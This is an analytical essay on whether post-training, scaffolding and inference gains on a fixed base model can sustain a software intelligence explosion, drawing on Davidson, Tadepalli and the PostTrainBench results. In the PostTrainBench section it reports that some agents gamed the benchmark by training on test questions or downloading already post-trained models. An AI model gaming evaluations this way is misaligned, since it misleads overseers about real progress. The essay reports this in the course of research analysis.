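A developer can also make AI researchers more productive without another pretraining run, through post-training, better scaffolding, longer reasoning and cheaper inference. If these gains are large enough, acceleration doesn't have to wait for pretraining, and the better guide is the version of Davidson's spreadsheet without retraining, in which the explosion takes about a third as long. The size of the gains depends on how many software doublings a single base model allows.

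### What each method adds to the AI workforce

Faster serving code and quantization take effect as soon as engineers have tested them. The developer can use the gain to run more copies of the model or to run the same number faster. Speed is usually worth more. With a λ of 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, whereas doubling their thinking speed lets them get nearly twice as much done, apart from the time they spend waiting for experiments.

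If the weights are fixed, these gains have a limit. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the model at most four times cheaper to run. If the chips do useful work a quarter of the time, perfect serving code would make it another four times cheaper. Together these savings are 16-fold, or four software doublings, one short of the five needed to double the pace of progress when N is 5. These figures are illustrative, and developers have already made some of the savings.

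Using more computation for each answer also improves a model's output immediately. The model can reason for longer, or make several attempts in parallel and choose the best. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses parallel computation. OpenAI tests Pro separately in some cases because the setting could change the risks. A fixed stock of chips produces a tenth as many answers if each answer uses ten times as much computation. That may be worthwhile for choosing which experiment to run, but not for routine coding.

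Better scaffolding and tools can take effect within seconds or days. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes such changes as fast, reversible and task-specific, with no risk that the model forgets what it knew. These changes mostly add to what the model can do. For example, a model that can run its own code can find mistakes it would otherwise miss.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the weights, so they take longer.

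| Change to a fixed base model | Time before it takes effect | Effect on the AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Faster serving code or quantization | As soon as engineers have tested it | More copies, or faster ones |
| More computation per answer | None | Better answers, but fewer of them |
| Scaffolding and tools | Seconds to days | More ability at particular tasks |
| Fine-tuning | Hours to days | More ability at particular tasks |
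| Reinforcement learning | Days to months | More ability and reliability, mainly where a program can check the answer |

### Turning long reasoning into training data

Developers can combine two of these methods in a loop. They let the model reason at length, keep the best results, and train the same model to match their quality with less reasoning. Then they let the improved model reason at length about harder problems. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

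Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 10% of its attempts. In 20 attempts, it has an 88% chance of solving the problem at least once. A program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the correct ones until it succeeds in 60% of first attempts. One attempt is then about two-thirds as likely to succeed as 20 attempts were before. The developer can use the compute this frees up to run more AI researchers, or to make 20 attempts at problems that the model could hardly ever solve before.

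The loop depends on recognising the better answers. This is easy for code with good tests, and hard for a decision about which research direction to pursue. It also takes more resources once AI is better than any human expert. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, written for Forethought, Davidson expects AI systems to need a lot of time and scarce computation to think up better examples, which might make each step take 50% longer. But if every step lengthens by about the same proportion, steps that would have been getting shorter still get shorter. Davidson would be surprised if data problems made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

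### Compute-equivalent gain

It is difficult to compare a web browser that helps a model answer factual questions with a prompt that helps it do arithmetic. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it:

- measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of computation C;
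- add the improvement and measure performance again;
- estimate C′, the training computation that a model would need to perform that well without the improvement;
- divide C′ by C.

If a tool helps a model as much as five times the training computation would have done, its compute-equivalent gain is 5.

They applied this to published results on methods that were current in 2023. Most methods had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The table gives some of their estimates. The last column is a separate calculation from the 2022 scaling rule, under which a model with 9 times the training computation is 3 times as large and so costs 3 times as much to run.

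| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per answer | Cost per answer of an equally good larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged | 4.5 times |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | Over 13 | 0.01% | Unchanged | 3.6 times |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times | 3 times |
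| An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 | None | 80 times | 3.2 times |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times | 5.1 times |

Teaching a model to use tools gives it some of the ability of a larger model without increasing the compute needed to run it. Step-by-step reasoning, the agent and the checker avoid a training run but take more compute to run than the larger model would, unless the true gains are far above these lower bounds. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would have to run fewer copies of its AI researchers to use these three methods.

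These gains are also task-specific. Fine-tuning on human instructions and preferences had a compute-equivalent gain of over 3,900 for following instructions and none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate because they relied on other people's experiments, and they didn't know how large the gains would be if the methods were combined. Developers have since built some of these methods into their models, and a model that already reasons step by step can't get the same gain again.

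### Several releases from one base model

OpenAI did not train a completely new base model between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later, in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* (2026). DataNorth's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5*, a secondary source, describes GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 as incremental refinements of one base. Together with the chain of Gemini Flash models, this suggests that developers now routinely release several models for each long pretraining run.

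Post-training can substantially improve a fixed base model. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference in capability between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss.

Reinforcement learning now takes a lot of time and computation. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) calls it the central and most compute-intensive stage of modern post-training. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a model with 106 billion weights whose developers spent two months post-training an existing base model on 512 NVIDIA H200 chips. Two months is almost as long as a frontier pretraining run.

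A larger cluster could shorten such a run, but only up to a point. With 100,000 of the same chips, the computation would take about seven hours if it could be divided perfectly. In reinforcement learning, however, the model has to finish its attempts at a task before the algorithm can learn from them. However many chips the developer has, 100 rounds of attempts and updates take at least 17 hours if each attempt takes ten minutes, and at least six weeks if each takes ten hours. Developers can overlap the rounds, but the model then learns from attempts made by a slightly older version of itself.

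This matters especially for AI research, because research tasks are long and often include their own training runs. Faster inference shortens the time spent running the model in each attempt, but not the time spent waiting for experiments. As developers train AI systems on longer projects, post-training could therefore bring back the delay it was supposed to avoid. Eth and Davidson noted in their 2025 report for Forethought that fine-tuning was taking longer and becoming more central to capabilities.

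### How much the base model limits reinforcement learning

The quality of the base model affects how much reinforcement learning can achieve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers took models from different points in pretraining and used the rest of a fixed computing budget for reinforcement learning. When the budget was small, most of it was best used for pretraining, because extra reinforcement learning couldn't make up for a weak starting point. The best share for reinforcement learning was higher when the budget was larger. In some cases, more pretraining raised the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed by more than the same amount of reinforcement learning did.

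Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* compares 14 base models of 3 to 35 billion weights with their post-trained versions. The post-trained versions do better with a few attempts at each problem, but the base models catch up when both get many. This suggests the base models could already solve most of these problems, if only occasionally. But *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) cites work in which prolonged reinforcement learning produced models that could solve problems their base models failed even with many attempts. The answer may therefore depend on how long the training lasts.

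Reliability is still valuable. If post-training raises a base model's success rate on a problem from one in 50 attempts to one in two, the same chips can solve 25 times as many problems of that kind. After that, the success rate can only double once more, to 100%. Further progress would have to come from shortening the model's reasoning or solving problems it couldn't solve before.

### AI agents that do post-training

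A feedback loop on a fixed base model would require AI systems to do the post-training themselves. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested how well they can do this. It gave each AI agent a small base model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip. The agents had to find their own data and write their own training code. The 28 tasks paired each of four base models with each of seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science, coding, function calling, creative writing and health advice.

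Training time was a constraint even at this scale. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 prepared about 203,000 coding examples and started training a model on them. Nearly six hours later, training was 38% complete, with nine hours to go. The training timed out, and the agent started again with 20,000 examples. After another round with 30,000, the trained model's score on the coding benchmark had risen from 0% to 37%.

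Rank and colleagues published results for models up to Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. *TrainExplorer*, a November 2026 paper by researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese institutions, added results for newer models.

| Who did the post-training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5% |
| Nobody (base models with worked examples in the prompt) | 18.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
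| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| GLM-5.2 with the TrainExplorer scaffold | 39.0% |
| The developers of the base models | 51.1% |

The agents have closed much of the gap in about a year and already beat the developers on some narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised one of Google's small Gemma models to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. That comparison favours the agent because it had to improve only one benchmark score, whereas Google was training a general-purpose model. Google's version will also have taken far more computation.

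Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a model that someone else had already post-trained. The benchmark uses an AI judge to detect this and gives agents it catches the base model's score. In a company where AI systems improved their successors with little supervision, people could mistake gains from this kind of cheating for real progress.

The TrainExplorer result shows that a scaffold can improve a fixed model's performance. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% in Claude Code, a general-purpose scaffold, and 39.0% in TrainExplorer. TrainExplorer gives the model a library of more than 300 research papers to choose methods from and makes it change one part of the training process at a time, so that the effect of each change is clear. In a test on one of the base models, the score was 37.8% with both features, 34.2% without the one-change rule and 32.5% without the library.

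Researchers have also started to train models on agents' post-training work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates post-training tasks and records how agents carry them out, so that developers can train the skill into a model's weights. Learning from recordings avoids some of the delay of reinforcement learning, because many agents can make recordings at once.

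The benchmark also allows a rough comparison between improving an old base and training a new one. If DataNorth is right, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 share a base. With OpenAI's own scaffold, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 21.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 20.2%. Each score has a margin of about 2.4 points, so there was no clear progress. In the *TrainExplorer* comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 19.0% and GPT-5.5, which has a new base, scored 27.2%. Three rounds of refinement seem to have done little for this research skill, while the model with the next base scored much higher. But this is only one benchmark, and OpenAI may have been aiming its refinements at other things. GPT-5.5 also had new post-training, so the new base may not explain all of the jump.

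### Two conditions for an explosion

Most models of a software intelligence explosion use a single number for the quality of AI software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses separate numbers for capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done per unit of computation on the tasks it can do. Better work on a task that AI could already do counts as a gain in efficiency.

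The distinction matters because research tasks depend on one another, so that plenty of work on some can't fully make up for a shortage on others. Tadepalli measures this with an elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), of 0.61. At zero, the scarcest kind of work would completely determine the total, and at higher values it is easier to substitute one kind for another. Two limits on research output follow. If L is the number of human researchers, and X is the amount of AI labour measured in human researchers, then

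research output ≤ L + X

research output ≤ L × (share of tasks only humans can do)^(−1/(1−σ))

If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises output only about sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. At 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. But if the developer's chips can run only the equivalent of ten AI researchers for each human one, output can't rise more than 11-fold, however many tasks AI can do. Output can therefore keep rising only if AI becomes both more capable and more efficient, because greater capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks.

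Tadepalli puts this into the standard growth equation. As the level of software A rises, efficiency rises in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only humans can do falls in proportion to A^(−μ). An explosion then requires both

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The smaller of the two determines whether progress keeps accelerating. The efficiency condition is the usual r > 1, applied to the cost of running AI.

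Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. The main estimate of efficiency growth comes from the falling price of getting a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. Excluding hardware improvements, this price fell about 3.2-fold a year for open models. Combining that rate with lower estimates from training gives efficiency growth of 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold. Research staff grew at 0.86 a year on the same scale. The ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

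To measure capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. He estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. The resulting estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

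Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different values for these inputs. Only capability was high enough in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the speed of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten.

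The model includes only the computation that runs AI researchers and leaves out training and experiments. Every improvement therefore takes effect immediately, as in Davidson's spreadsheet without retraining. The model also assumes that some tasks always remain for humans, so it doesn't describe research after full automation. Once AI can do every task, the capability condition no longer matters and only efficiency can limit progress.

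### What a frozen base does to the two conditions

Tadepalli's growth rates come from a period when developers kept training new base models. Freezing the base model would remove part of that growth. The table shows how the central estimates change if only some of it remains and research effort grows as before.

| Share of past growth that remains | Efficiency returns | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|
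| 100% | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.69 |

The condition still holds if capability growth falls by up to about 70%, but it fails if efficiency growth falls by more than about 6%. This is a problem for the idea of accelerating on a fixed base, because much of the progress in efficiency has come from new models. The science-question prices fell partly because developers trained smaller networks that did as well as older, larger ones, and a developer with a frozen base can't do that. Similarly, OpenAI says GPT-5.5 takes no longer per token than GPT-5.4 and needs significantly fewer tokens for the same coding tasks, but GPT-5.5 has a new base.

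The figures Davidson and Houlden use imply that about 30% of software progress comes from post-training. If efficiency kept 30% of its growth, its returns would be below 1 even at the top of Tadepalli's 95% interval (0.3 × 2.52 = 0.76). The 30% is a rough figure for a different measure of progress, and reinforcement learning that makes a model more reliable would count towards efficiency here. Post-training and scaffolding seem best at adding ability, but Tadepalli finds that efficiency is more likely to be in short supply.

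### Do the improvements run out?

Ord expects improvements to scaffolding alone to run out quickly because the fastest feedback loops change only a tiny part of what makes an AI system good at research (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may make some progress, but Ord considers it very unlikely to take off if the model inside never changes.

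*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) gives a more formal version. If an agent's work has a maximum quality and each round of revision improves it, the gains can't add up to more than the distance to the maximum, so they must shrink towards zero. A better scaffold can extend what the agent can do, but the paper assumes that the frozen model sets a final ceiling. Choosing the best answer from many copies reaches the ceiling of the best copy sooner but doesn't raise it.

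Claude models revised their solutions to 55 real software problems over four rounds, and the gain per round fell towards zero. Across 30 runs from this one model family, a majority of the runs failed on 42% of the problems, so a majority vote among them would have failed on those too. The results fit the theory but don't prove it, because the problems left after each round were also the hardest ones, and records of human programmers from before AI tools show a similar decline. The proposed test, holding the model fixed and adding scaffold features one at a time, has not yet been done.

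Research productivity could also keep rising after quality reaches a ceiling. Once an agent solves nearly every problem of some kind, a better scaffold could still help it solve them with less computation.

In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson reply that if training runs became the bottleneck, researchers would have a strong reason to work on methods that don't need them. These methods include scaffolding, prompting, shorter fine-tuning and new ways to modify parts of an existing model. AI research might even move to systems that need no training. Their argument has some historical support, since reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became a major source of progress within a couple of years once developers put serious effort into it.

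Moving researchers to a field doesn't necessarily improve its returns. Suppose that pretraining improvements and fixed-base improvements multiply each other, as Eth and Davidson assume, and that each follows the growth equation. Their returns then add up to the total r. A developer that moved everyone to post-training would find the next few improvements sooner, but each doubling of cumulative effort would still bring only the post-training share of r. For progress to accelerate on a fixed base, that share has to be above 1.

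Eth and Davidson estimate that post-training and faster inference might raise r by up to a factor of two, so these would account for at most half of it. For that half to exceed 1 on its own, total r would have to be above 2. If the share is 30%, the total has to be above 3.3. Their range for r, after allowing for a fixed stock of chips, is roughly 0.5 to 2, with the upper end applying if prompting and scaffolding can produce large gains. So their reply works if researchers find new methods with much better returns than past post-training, and such methods may exist. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that every approach without long training runs could fail, or could fail to sustain progress.

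### Filling the gap between base models

Improvements to a fixed base model could matter a great deal even if they don't sustain an explosion indefinitely, because they might only need to keep progress going until the next base model is ready.

If N is 5 and the first software doubling takes one month, then with no wait for retraining, software would improve about 12-fold in the first three months and 150-fold in the next three, and would reach infinity before the end of the third three-month period. To stay on the same path, a developer that trains a new base model every three months would need that much improvement from post-training, scaffolding and inference during each training run.

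A 12-fold improvement looks possible, at least for some kinds of work, since single methods in the 2023 survey had compute-equivalent gains of that size. The next 150-fold would be much harder. Scaffolds, training data and test problems carry over to the new base model, but the developer has to repeat the reinforcement learning, and improvements it has already built in can't be counted again. Post-training also uses chips that the pretraining run needs. Fixed-base gains could therefore make up for most of the delay from the first run or two. After that, progress would fall behind the path without retraining unless the runs became shorter.
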